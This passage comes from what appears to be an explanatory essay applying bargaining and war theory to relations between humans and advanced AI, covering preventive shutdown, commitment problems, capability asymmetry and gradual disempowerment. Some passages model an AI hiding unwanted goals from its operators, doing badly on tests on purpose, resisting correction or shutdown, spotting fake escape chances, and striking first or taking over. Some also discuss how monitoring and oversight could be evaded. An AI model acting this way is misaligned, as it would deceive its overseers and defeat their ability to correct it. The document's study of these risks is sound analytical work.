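| Resources | Each side has its own star | Both sides use the same chips and electricity | Conflict |
| Final strike | Hard to guarantee | Easy for the operators until the AI spreads | Conflict |
| Growth in capability | Unknown, and observed late | Large changes within months | Conflict |

The clearest difference between AI and extraterrestrials is how easily we could communicate with them. In *Alien Encounter at Penn* (2016), a linguist points out that human biology might not suit even the basic way aliens produce and interpret signals. An AI trained on our writing already knows our languages and conventions. It can also exchange thousands of messages with its operators before its abilities change much, whereas civilizations 200 light years apart would wait 400 years for one reply. But Liu's third step still applies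 when communication is fast, because a hostile AI can also write a friendly message.

Operators have a partial answer because they control what the AI sees. They can give it a fake chance to escape and watch what it does, much as Korhonen's hunters set out bait. An AI that can't tell a real chance from a fake one has a reason to take neither. This works only until the AI learns to tell them apart, and its good behavior before then might reveal little about its goals.

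The effect of growing capability shows up if we give the two sides in Ou's model different chances of success. The threshold for each side is then

1 − q + K/(q′M),

where q is its own chance of success, q′ is its opponent's, K is the cost of striking and M is the loss from being destroyed. Suppose the off switch works 99% of the time and using it costs the operators 1% of what they would lose in a takeover. If the AI's own attack would succeed 5% of the time, the operators should strike when they think an attack is more than 21% likely. If it would succeed 50% of the time, their threshold falls to 3%. The AI's threshold, ignoring its costs, falls from 95% to 50% over the same period. So each side becomes quicker to strike as the AI improves, even if neither becomes more hostile. The model leaves out pauses and other half measures, which could keep both thresholds higher.

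Liu's advice to stay silent applies to AI more directly than his advice to strike. An AI can't hide its existence from its operators, but it may be able to hide its goals. Suppose the operators have a 20% chance of discovering an unwanted goal if the AI doesn't admit to it, and that discovery raises the chance of deletion from 10% to 60%. Admitting to the goal makes discovery certain, so it adds 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percentage points, to the risk of deletion. If discovery raised that risk only to 15%, honesty would add 4 points, and a modest reward might make it worthwhile.

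Later AIs may also find out how earlier ones were treated. If companies delete every system that admits to an unwelcome goal, and reports of this end up in training data, later systems could learn to hide such goals.

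## Why a peaceful bargain might fail

An AI that hides its goals can't bargain over them. If it says openly what it wants and its operators believe it, both sides can compare a fight with a deal, knowing that a fight would destroy things they could otherwise have used. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders ever go to war when they could agree beforehand on terms that reflect who would probably win. Goldstein applies Fearon's answers to AI and concludes that there is a significant chance of war, even if both sides act rationally.

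### The bargaining range

Goldstein treats everything the two sides want as a single pot of resources worth 1. A war destroys a fraction d of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. If the AI would win with probability p, it can expect p(1 − d) from fighting, and humans can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). With even odds and a fifth of the pot destroyed, each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

Now suppose they agree on a share x for the AI, which leaves 1 − x for humans. The AI prefers this to war if x is greater than p(1 − d). Humans prefer it if 1 − x is greater than (1 − p)(1 − d). Both therefore prefer the deal when x lies between

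p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

In the example, any share between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both sides than war. (An archived draft of Goldstein's paper gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which would shrink this range to a single point.)

The two limits always differ by d, the share of the pot that war would destroy. The balance of power moves the range up or down but doesn't change its width. If d is 0.2, an AI with a 20% chance of winning could get between 0.16 and 0.36 of the pot, and one with a 90% chance could get between 0.72 and 0.92.

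Some disputes seem impossible to divide in this way. Operators can't half delete an AI, for example. Fearon thinks most disputes have more room for compromise than this suggests, since one side can pay the other or concede on another issue. The political scientist Robert Powell points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the two sides could even draw lots with the same odds as a war. At even odds, a lottery for the whole pot is worth 0.5 to each side, compared with 0.4 from fighting. But the loser would have to accept the result. An AI that lost would have to let its operators delete it, even though it could still fight a war with a 50% chance of winning.

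### Disagreement about strength

The bargaining range disappears if both sides are too confident. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of the pot, and the AI puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 while humans put theirs at 0.7. The AI will demand at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the pot, and humans will demand at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. These demands add up to 1.2 times the pot, so no split can satisfy both sides.

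In general, no deal is possible if the two estimates add up to more than

1 / (1 − d),

which is 1.25 when d is 0.2. A little overconfidence is therefore harmless. If each side puts its chance at 0.6, each demands 0.48, and they can still settle. If war would destroy at least half of the pot, no disagreement about the odds could rule out a deal. Overconfidence is most dangerous when both sides expect the fight to be cheap, as operators might if they thought they could shut the AI down in a few minutes.

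Goldstein gives several reasons why an AI's strength would be unusually hard to judge. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test. Humans and AI would have no earlier war to learn from, and they would fight partly with new weapons, perhaps more over control of the internet than over land. Some human weapons, such as germs, would not harm a machine. Researchers also understand little about how AI systems reach their decisions, and the systems can behave unexpectedly in situations unlike their training.

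However, two sides can be equally uncertain and still agree. Two people who know nothing about a coin will both say that heads is 50% likely. Goldstein accepts this but gives three reasons to expect AIs and humans to disagree. They may draw different conclusions from the same data. Humans may be overconfident, because many doubt that an AI could ever disobey, and someone who thinks humanity is certain to win sees no need to bargain. Finally, each side has an incentive to bluff.

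Fearon would accept only the last of these for fully rational opponents. He argues that two rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate, so they can disagree only if one side knows something the other doesn't. Even then, they could share what they know and settle. To explain a war, we need to know why they would hide this information or lie about it.

Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. If we put the Russian estimate at 95%, the two sides' estimates add up to 145%, and a deal was possible only if the war would destroy at least 31% of what was at stake. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but it couldn't correct Russia's mistake by explaining how it planned to win, because the Russians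 could then have prepared for the attack.

An AI that had found a flaw in its operators' security would be in Japan's position. It could prove its strength by telling them about the flaw, but they would then fix it. The operators might have secrets too, such as monitoring that the AI hasn't noticed, which would stop working if they revealed it.

Claiming to be strong achieves little, since a weak AI would make the same claim. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. Fearon concludes that a threat is convincing only if making it has a downside that would deter a bluffer. An AI could break into a real network to show what it can do, but its operators might reasonably treat this as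 the start of an attack.

Even a side that reasons perfectly may knowingly risk a war. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is either 60% or 20%. The AI knows which, but humans know only that it has a 30% chance of being the strong type. With d at 0.2, a strong AI will accept 0.48 of the pot and a weak one will accept 0.16. If humans offer 0.48, they avoid war and keep 0.52. If they offer 0.16, a weak AI accepts and leaves them 0.84, but a strong one fights, and they can expect only 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The low offer is worth

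0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.684

on average. Humans therefore do better to make it and accept a 30% chance of war. They should make the generous offer only if they think the AI is more than about 62% likely to be strong. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that uncertainty of this kind makes explaining a particular war like explaining why a coin came up heads.

Goldstein recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in war, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games that include AI. In the example above, a reliable test would remove the risk, because humans could offer each type exactly what it would accept. But an AI planning a surprise attack would have a reason to do badly on the test, and a weak AI wanting a better deal would have a reason to look strong.

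### Shifting power and preventive attack

War can also break out when both sides agree on each side's odds of winning, if those odds are about to change. Suppose there are two periods, each with a pot worth 1, and whoever wins a war in the first period takes both pots. War destroys a fifth of each pot. Humanity's chance of winning is 0.7 now, so it can expect 2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.12 from fighting immediately.

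To prevent this, the AI could let humans have the entire first pot. In the second period, though, it will be stronger and will offer only enough to stop them from fighting. If humanity's chance of winning has fallen to h by then, that offer is 0.8h. The most humans can expect from peace is therefore 1 + 0.8h.

| Humanity's later chance of winning | Value of war now | Most that peace can offer |
|---|---|---|
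| 0.7 | 1.12 | 1.56 |
| 0.2 | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| 0.15 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0.05 | 1.12 | 1.04 |

If humans expect their chance of winning a war to fall below 15%, they do better to launch a preventive attack than to wait. Yet both sides would do better under some peaceful deals. If humans got 0.6 of each pot and the AI got 0.4, humans would have 1.2 in total instead of the 1.12 they could expect from war, and the AI would have 0.8 instead of 0.48. The AI would gain by promising this split now, but there is a commitment problem, because it would have no reason to keep the promise in the second period. Fearon stresses that the declining side may fight even if it doesn't fear a later attack, because it wants to avoid the peace it would have to accept. In the last row of the table, that peace gives humans 4% of the second pot.

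The result depends on who sets the later terms. The rising side sets them in Fearon's model, which the table follows, but the declining side does in Powell's version. Humans whose chance of winning had fallen to 0.05 would then offer the AI 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 and keep 0.24. Peace would be worth 1.24 to them, so they would not attack. Whether humans could set the terms for a stronger AI probably depends on what it still needed from them.

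The two-period example also makes peace look easier than it may be, because the first pot is half of everything there is to divide. If power shifts soon and the future is long, the AI has little time to pay humans in advance. Powell shows that if both sides are patient enough, war follows when the rising side's chance of winning increases in one step by more than

d / (1 − d).

When d is 0.2, this is 25 percentage points. In the table, a fall in humanity's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.2 left room for peace, but here it would lead to war.

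A slower shift in power gives the AI more time to make concessions. Suppose there are three periods, so attacking immediately is worth 1.68 to humans. If their chance of winning drops straight from 0.7 to 0.05, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 1.08, and they attack. If it drops to 0.5 in the second period and 0.05 only in the third, they can still insist in the second period on a total of 0.8 from the last two pots. Peace is then worth up to 1.8, which is more than war.

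Goldstein expects AI's power to grow quickly. More data and computing power have improved models fairly predictably, some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and AI increasingly helps to improve other AI. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, which strengthens his point. But an AI's chance of winning doesn't rise in step with its abilities. It might hardly change through years of steady improvement, then jump when the AI no longer needed people to run its power supply. In this model, such a jump would be more dangerous than a gradual rise to the same level.

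Even operators with a reliable off switch can have a strong motive for a preventive attack. Suppose they are 99% sure the switch works, and using it would destroy 2% of each pot. Shutting the AI down now is worth 2 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 1.94. If they expect the switch to be just as reliable later, peace is worth up to 1.97, and they can wait. But if they expect its reliability to fall below about 96%, nothing the AI could offer would be as good as shutting it down today.

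An AI in this position would have a reason to help keep the switch working. Fearon notes that a rising state may similarly gain by giving up some of its new strength if that prevents an attack. However, Goldstein warns that the AI might expect a preventive attack and strike first.

Goldstein is also pessimistic about bargains that change the balance of power. He compares them with the dispute over the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground gained a military advantage. Letting an AI improve itself would make it stronger, and accepting an off switch would make it weaker. He sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift power a little.

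However, Powell adapts one of Fearon's later models and finds that two sides can trade strength peacefully in small amounts. In this model, war occurs only if a concession causes a large jump in strength, again at least 25 percentage points when d is 0.2. Operators might therefore let an AI improve in small steps and test it after each one. An off switch is harder to divide, although operators could agree to have one in some data centers and not in others.

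The advantage of striking first causes a similar problem, because a side that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to strike. Suppose the odds are even, but attacking first raises either side's chance of winning to 60%. Each side then needs 48% of the pot to hold off attacking, so they can still agree. If attacking first raises the chance to 65%, each needs 52%, and no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war on their own. He thinks they mostly narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes bluffing and misjudgment more dangerous.

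Even when the odds of winning a war are stable, peace can be expensive to maintain. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In the simple model, no division can satisfy both sides once they spend more of what they are dividing on guarding against each other than a war would destroy. People might approach this point with an AI that they had to monitor constantly and couldn't trust with useful work.

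These examples treat humanity as one player, but its leaders may have interests of their own. Goldstein suggests that a government might start a war on AI to distract voters from economic trouble. Some scholars think Argentina's rulers invaded the Falklands in 1982 for a similar reason. In Powell's model of rival factions, such motives could prevent a settlement. Suppose the ruling party gets 90% of humanity's share while it is in power and 10% otherwise. It has a 50% chance of staying in power in peacetime, and a 90% chance if humans win a war. If humanity's chance of winning is 0.7 and d is 0.2, the party would accept peace only if humans got at least 92% of the pot, but the AI would fight rather than let them have more than 76%.

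### Limits on war and missing focal points

After a war has started, both sides may still be better off limiting it. Goldstein uses these payoffs for each side:

| | Opponent fights a limited war | Opponent fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Fight a limited war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fight a total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

These are the payoffs from the example of the householder and the burglar, divided by ten, so the threshold is again one half.

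Schelling argued that people coordinate using focal points, which are solutions that stand out to everyone. If several people will win a prize by all naming the same positive number, they tend to choose 1. In war, a coastline or a ban on poison gas can be a focal point, because each side expects the other to recognize it. For example, China and the United States fought each other in Korea without attacking each other's territory.

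Limits on how wars are fought work best when both sides have similar things to protect. One army spares the other's cities partly because it has cities of its own. Goldstein points out that an AI might have no civilians, cities or territory, so humans would have nothing comparable to spare in return. Humans would even struggle to follow the custom of answering in kind if nothing they could do to the AI resembled what it had done to them.

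To create such limits, Goldstein suggests separating civilian AIs from military ones, or publishing a "price list" that matches each human city to a cluster of computers. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed lists of this kind in 1955. Goldstein also suggests giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides could recognize a border.

Fearon thinks two states should be able to solve this kind of problem easily by talking, since both prefer the same outcome. An AI and its operators share a language, so they could agree to leave hospitals alone. But Goldstein's payoffs make such an agreement hard to trust. A side planning total war gets 0.3 if its opponent holds back and 0.1 otherwise, so it would make the same promise as a side that meant it. A border or a price list could still help by making violations obvious.

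Missing focal points are a weaker reason to expect war than information problems and shifting power, because they mainly explain why a war might get worse. They could even make war less likely to start. If both sides expect any fight to become total and to destroy more of what they are fighting over, there is a wider range of bargains that both would prefer to war.

### Goldstein's remedies and the limit of his model

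To limit shifts in power, Goldstein proposes slowing the growth of AI capabilities and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. To make peace more valuable, he would encourage trade, partly through the property and contract rights that he and Salib propose. He also wants AIs to live under democratic government, either as citizens of existing democracies or in one of their own, because democracies almost never fight each other.

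Some of these ideas conflict. Antarctica might provide a clear border, but it would also give AIs a base that humans could not easily search or switch off, much like Karnofsky's AI headquarters. Goldstein wants AIs to resemble humans so that the two sides judge evidence in the same way. He also wants AIs to have very different designs, so that they would find it harder to organize against people, but those designs could not all resemble human thinking equally well. The evidence about democracies comes from states run by humans, and the rule of one vote each would be hard to apply to an AI that could copy itself a million times before an election.

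Goldstein considers only AIs with roughly human-level power, which leaves bargaining between very unequal sides as a separate problem. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 1% of what was at stake, a bargaining range would still exist, but it would leave humans with only 1% to 2%. Goldstein's argument about shifting power suggests that AIs might not stay at the human level for long. Bargaining would then be most likely to succeed during a short period, and humans who knew that period was ending would have a motive to attack while it lasted.

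### Whether greater intelligence would prevent these failures

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) argues that AIs with general abilities might not avoid war just because they are capable, even when some available deal would leave both sides better off. We might expect more intelligent agents to avoid such a war, since it looks like a mistake. The main reason they might not, given in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), is that bargaining often fails because of the incentives the two sides face, so general advances in AI may not solve the problem by default.

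Greater intelligence should help if an AI and its operators disagree only because one of them has analyzed the evidence badly, since a better analyst could explain the error. But intelligence doesn't remove the incentive to bluff, and may make a bluff more convincing. It also doesn't help with shifting power, which causes conflict in the two-period example even though both sides know everything and reason perfectly.

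More information can even do harm. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that in some games a defender does worse on average with a well-informed AI than with no AI. The AI could avoid this by committing in advance to reveal nothing. Without that commitment, nobody would believe it would stay silent, because once it learned the facts it would have an incentive to disclose them.

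Advanced AIs might be able to make commitments that humans can't. In the two-period example, suppose humanity's chance of winning falls to 0.05. Without a binding promise, humans would get only 4% of the second pot. If the AI gave them the first pot and could bind itself to leave them more than 12% of the second, they would no longer gain by attacking, so a fairly small commitment would be enough to prevent the war.

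*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how two AIs might use such commitments. Each chooses a program to bargain for it, and the program's demands can depend on what it learns about the other program. One AI might instruct its program to demand everything if it can prove that the other will give in, and otherwise to accept no less than half. DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information in Fearon's sense. The AIs can still end up in conflict because each may have to commit before it knows what the other has chosen. For example, one might lock in a demand for 50% while the other locks in 70%.

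A small example shows why an AI would take this risk. Suppose two AIs are dividing something worth 1, and war is worth 0.4 to each. Each can either insist on 0.55 or stay flexible. If both are flexible, each gets 0.5. If only one insists, it gets 0.55 and the other gets 0.45. If both insist, they fight. Insisting is better for an AI that thinks the other is less than 50% likely to insist. If both put that chance at 40%, both insist and they fight, even though each chose reasonably given its beliefs.

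More flexible commitments might prevent this. DiGiovanni mentions programs that reopen negotiations when their first demands conflict, and tools that would let others check an AI's commitments by reading its internal workings. Another possibility is a surrogate goal, which an AI adds to its original goals so that opponents threaten the new one instead. Carrying out such a threat would then do less damage. His model does not show that AIs would develop these proposed tools in time or choose to use them.

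Humans can't prove that they will keep a bargain by showing an AI their source code. Even if researchers could verify an AI's commitments perfectly, the AI would still have to trust human promises, which a new company board or government could break.

If humans couldn't check an AI's commitment directly, the AI would have to show restraint through its behavior. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a related problem between states. One state is close to a decisive strategic advantage and wants to convince another that it won't abuse that advantage, so that the other doesn't start a preventive war. Its signal is convincing only if a state planning abuse would be unwilling to send it. This test is hard for an AI to pass, because an AI that expected to control nearly everything later could give up almost anything now and still come out ahead.

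Inspection might provide better evidence, but checking whether a state has kept an agreement can also reveal secrets that make the state easier to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite research that attributes many failures of arms control to this problem. It could be especially severe for an AI. Operators who understood its internal workings well enough to verify that it would keep a promise might also understand them well enough to retrain it, and would then have less need to offer it a deal.

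## Terms of peace when one side is far stronger

Humans could make peace with a far stronger AI and still end up badly off, like someone who hands a wallet to an armed robber. Both the robber and the victim prefer that deal to a shooting, but the victim would have been better off if they had never met.

Most research on bargaining between humans and AI is about whether they would fight. In the preprint *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni asks instead whether a peaceful bargain would leave humans better off than they were before AI. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners mutualism. Mohseni argues that mutualism between humans and AI won't last as AI becomes more capable, unless the AI cares about humans.

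### What bargaining guarantees

In Mohseni's model, the baseline is what humans had before AI, and the disagreement point is what they would have if bargaining failed. Bargaining guarantees them only the disagreement point, which may be much lower than the baseline. Humans could fall below the baseline even without a war, because an AI could outbid them for land, energy and materials.

Humans get a share x of the available resources and the AI gets the rest. Human welfare is

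1 − e^(−sx),

where s measures how much people can do with what they have. Before AI, humans had everything and s was 1, so their baseline was about 0.632. New technology raises s. If it rises to 4, a quarter of the resources gives people the same welfare as before, so the share they need is 0.25.

Suppose a failed bargain would leave humans with 0.316, half of their baseline. An AI that held all the bargaining power, perhaps because it was more patient or could act faster, would offer them just enough to match that, about 9.5% of the resources. The result holds even if the AI could produce nothing without human help, as long as 9.5% is enough to keep people working. In that case people would be indispensable and still lose half of their baseline, whereas the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whom Mohseni quotes, hopes that people who remain indispensable will keep their bargaining power.

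### Two sources of leverage

Leverage is what a side can withhold from the other or inflict on it. To measure human leverage, let θ be the fraction of the AI's output that it could still produce without people, so that 1 − θ is its dependence on them. Let γ be the fraction that humans could destroy if bargaining failed. An AI with capability κ produces κ(1 − x) if it leaves humans a share x and they cooperate. Without a deal, it produces κ(θ − γ). An AI that cares nothing for humans prefers the deal only if

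x < (1 − θ) + γ.

Humans can therefore stay as well off as before only while the AI's dependence on them, plus the damage they can do to it, exceeds the share of resources they need. The table shows this condition for humans who need 25%.

| What the AI could produce without humans | What humans could destroy | Most the AI would give up | Can humans keep their baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 45% | Yes |
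| 90% | 5% | 15% | No |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | Yes, but only by threat |
| 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% | No |

Capability κ doesn't appear in the condition because it multiplies the AI's output by the same amount with or without a deal. An AI that became a hundred times as capable but needed people just as much would concede the same share. However, capability affects how much threats are worth. If humans can destroy a fixed amount of output equal to 30% of what the AI produces today, that amount will be only 0.3% of its output when it produces a hundred times as much. This is the difference between the last two rows.

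"Yes" in the table means that an acceptable deal exists, but humans might still fail to get it. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of numbers in his model. In 62% of them, some deal would have left both sides better off than without each other, but the two sides reached such a deal in only 37% of the combinations if the AI did not care about humans at all. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

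Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that AI will come to depend less on humans. Robots that could mine, build chips and repair power stations would end the dependence, but the economy might keep producing new tasks for people. Biology has examples of both outcomes. Mitochondria have survived inside cells that still need them, while a microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way to do the same job.

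People also have leverage only if the AI can't replace them with other people. If several identical groups can supply what it needs, they will undercut each other until each gets no more than it would without a deal. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the AI's essential inputs. This group keeps its baseline even if the AI doesn't care about it, until the AI could produce more than 92% of its output alone. Everyone else needs the AI's care to keep their baseline much earlier. But the example also assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose. When Mohseni removed those assumptions, they didn't need the AI's care when it could produce half its output alone.

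### How much an independent AI would have to care

Once the AI needs nothing from humans and they can't hurt it, its only reason to leave them anything is that it cares what happens to them. Mohseni calls the degree of this care alignment, α. It is the weight the AI puts on human welfare, and the remaining 1 − α is the weight on its own goal. To leave humans the share x they need, the AI gives up κx of its own output. In return, humans get their baseline welfare b. The AI gains by its own standards only if αb is greater than (1 − α)κx, so α has to be greater than

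κx / (κx + b).

| Capability κ | Share humans need x | Minimum alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.28 |

In the first three rows, the AI gives up more as it becomes more capable, while humans gain the same amount. It must therefore care more about humans relative to its own goal, and the minimum moves closer to perfect alignment.

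This depends on the AI having what Mohseni calls insatiable goals. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible will always have a use for the land a city stands on, and a more capable AI can make more paperclips from it. An AI that wants only a million paperclips loses nothing by leaving the city alone once it has them. If the value of resources to the AI stopped growing once κ reached 1, the minimum would stay at 0.28 however capable the AI became.

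The last row shows another way to avoid the problem, which is for technology to make people a hundred times better at using resources while the AI becomes a hundred times more capable. People would then need only 0.25% of the total, and the minimum wouldn't rise. Mohseni replies that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only so far. Enlarging the economy alone doesn't help, because an AI whose goal has no diminishing returns gives up the same number of paperclips by sparing a city whether it owns the rest of the solar system or only the rest of the Earth.

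The numbers also depend on the units. Multiplying all the human payoffs by 100, so that b became 63.2, would change nothing for anyone, but it would lower the minimum at κ = 100 from 0.98 to 0.28. Engineers therefore can't use a figure such as 0.98 to determine how well they need to train a real system. Mohseni claims only that, in any fixed units, the minimum approaches perfect alignment as an AI with insatiable goals becomes more capable.

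### Whether an AI would leave humans alone

An AI that no longer needs humans might also have little reason to bother them. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) and his replies to readers, Matthew Barnett argues that as people become less important to the economy, AIs can harm them more easily but gain less by doing so. He gives the example of hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in the way of a modern person's plans because they don't run any governments. If they did, people who disliked their policies might have a reason to oppose them.

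Barnett anticipates the reply that humans might be more like wild animals, which people kill by clearing forests without meaning to harm them. He gives three reasons to expect better treatment. Humans can negotiate and make agreements. AIs might protect weaker agents because they expect to be the weaker ones when more advanced AIs arrive, much as people protect the elderly partly because they will be old themselves. And people might enhance their own abilities, perhaps by uploading their minds to computers. He thinks humans could probably still get a comfortable retirement and be no worse off than if AI had never existed, though he admits he hasn't fully defended this.

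Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's argument. If an AI can get what it wants without taking anything from humans, they are no worse off when bargaining fails, even though mutualism has ended. But Mohseni argues that an AI with insatiable goals would want what humans have. It might want a valley for solar panels even if it had no quarrel with the people there. The hunter-gatherer example supports this reply better than it supports Barnett's argument, since farmers and states took most of the hunter-gatherers' land without needing to see them as a threat.

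Humans might also want more than a comfortable life. If they value being able to correct the AI, an AI that cares about its own goal has a reason to refuse, even if that goal is modest. In Mohseni's extension of the model, let c be the weight humans put on control, g the value to the AI of its goal, and ρ the chance that humans use their control to correct it. The AI then has to have an alignment of at least

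ρg / (ρg + c).

With c at 0.2 and g at 1, this is about 0.33 if the chance of correction is 10%, and 0.82 if it is 90%. So the better the oversight works, the more the AI has to care about humans to accept that oversight.

Barnett's argument is strongest for an AI that has limited wants or can easily get resources elsewhere. A new AI on Earth could not easily get resources elsewhere.

### Comparative advantage

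Salib and Goldstein's example of a tax lawyer who pays someone slower to do her tax return illustrates comparative advantage. The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion) that people could keep earning a living in the same way after AI became better than them at everything, as long as its computing power had more valuable uses.

Smith adds that more abundant computing power wouldn't defeat the argument, because a richer society would also find more valuable uses for it. But like Salib and Goldstein, he sees a weakness in the argument, because people need energy too. If AI's owners could turn energy directly into more AI, they might bid up its price until people couldn't afford food. Horses kept their comparative advantage at pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but people found more profitable uses for the land and labor that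 horses required.

When Smith republished the post, he stressed that he had claimed only that well-paid jobs were possible, and suggested that laws might have to limit how much land and energy data centers use. *Why I'm worried about job loss* similarly argues that comparative advantage implies human work will have some value, but doesn't determine how many jobs there will be or what they will pay.

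In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage means only that the AI produces somewhat less without humans, so θ is below 1. For people to keep their baseline, the share of output the AI would lose without them has to be larger than the share of resources they need. If the AI would lose 10% of its output and people need 25% of the resources, they can all have jobs and still be much poorer than before. Competition between AIs for human workers could raise people's share to the full 10%, but no further, because no AI would pay more than their help was worth.

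The argument is still useful because governments could act on it by capping data centers, which would keep computing power scarce and leave more energy for people. But someone would have to enforce the cap against companies or AIs that might gain enormously by breaking it.

### Law that binds both sides

Some writers hope that law could protect humans even if nobody needed their work. According to Mohseni, the economist Robin Hanson thinks a law that everyone accepts matters more than shared values, because humans could live on income from what they own, as a retired shareholder lives on dividends. Hanson's approach goes further than the trading rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, because it doesn't require people to have anything to sell.

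Mohseni replies by asking who would enforce the law. If humans do, they have to deter the AI from theft with penalties that keep pace with what it could gain. If other AIs do, humans' safety from theft depends on whether those AIs care about them. The law might also be a constraint inside the AI, but that would be a kind of alignment.

In his model, AI enforcement could break down. Suppose aligned AIs leave humans 25% of their resources and misaligned ones leave nothing, so the misaligned ones have more to invest and grow faster. Enforcement keeps them rare only if their expected penalty exceeds 25% of their resources. If the penalty is half of what they own, monitors have to catch more than half of them. Now suppose that the monitors are AIs from the same population, that misaligned monitors report nobody, and that a fully aligned population would catch 90% of offenders. Enforcement then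 fails once misaligned AIs exceed about 44% of the population, and they take over.

In the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a related objection. He thinks human law works because about 99% of people want to follow norms, so they will punish offenders even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. He argues that a society of AIs without this motive would have to worry that any judge, soldier or tax inspector might break the rules. Barnett replies that people respect property and contracts mostly because those systems proved useful, and that AIs facing similar problems should adopt similar rules.

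AIs far stronger than humans might still protect property rights, but not necessarily those of humans. Barnett's strongest argument is that AIs with different goals would want protection from each other, and a system that allowed theft from the weak would threaten most of them sooner or later. Yet people have often protected property among themselves while seizing it from outsiders. European settlers in North America, for example, took Indigenous land even though they had courts and land registries.

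Byrnes also points out that some "negotiated" outcomes are extortion. As the AIs have less to lose from war and humans have less to offer, the deal gets worse, until humans are perhaps "allowed to die painlessly if they don't resist". This extreme case follows from the same logic as Mohseni's result, since a bargain guarantees nothing to a side that would get nothing without a deal. Law would help most if people established it while AIs still needed them, because, as Goldstein argues about shifting power, a side that expects to grow stronger can't easily make its promises believable.

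### Losing influence without an attack

Humans could also lose their leverage without any AI threatening them or breaking a law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy and labor receives about 60% of national income. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. People also influence these systems deliberately, such as by voting, but the paper argues that the need for human participation may matter more.

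Ordinary competition could remove that need. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to one that lets AI decide. A government that keeps human analysts and soldiers may fear falling behind a rival that doesn't. As fewer people earn wages, companies have less reason to make what people want, and governments have less reason to educate or listen to them. Culture could change too. Ideas that ruin the people who hold them have usually died out with those people, but AIs could keep such ideas going.

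People might try to use one system to repair another. For instance, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the government for money, and the government would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live off oil or similar income and can ignore their citizens. The companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the government.

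The decline might be hard to notice because people could be getting richer. Suppose 95% of the economy serves humans and grows by 3% a year, while the other 5% serves AI operations and grows by 15%. After 50 years, people consume more than four times as much, but the part of the economy that serves them has shrunk to about 7%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford food or housing, perhaps because AI systems have outbid them for land and energy. In a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett complained that the word "disempowerment" tends to blur this distinction, since humans could receive less than 1% of the world's income and still have a high standard of living. In Mohseni's model, 1% would be enough to keep the baseline if technology made people 100 times better at using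 resources. But they would no longer have much say over the other 99%, or any guarantee of keeping their 1%.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. This assumption is a weakness because a process that takes decades gives voters and governments many chances to interrupt it. The argument also depends on human influence falling roughly as fast as human usefulness, but influence sometimes falls much more slowly. Pensioners do little paid work but have a lot of political power in many democracies. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil, and has remained one. These examples are encouraging, but pensioners and Norwegians live in states that humans still run. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even dictators have needed human security forces, and nobody has yet tested what happens without them.

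### Intelligence or replaceability

In this process, whether AI can replace people matters more than whether it is smarter than them. Tractors were no smarter than horses, but the number of horses and mules in the United States still collapsed. Oil has no intelligence, yet it can make a government less dependent on its taxpayers. An AI slightly worse than a typical employee but a hundredth of the cost could take a great deal of work from people, while a brilliant system too expensive to run might take very little.

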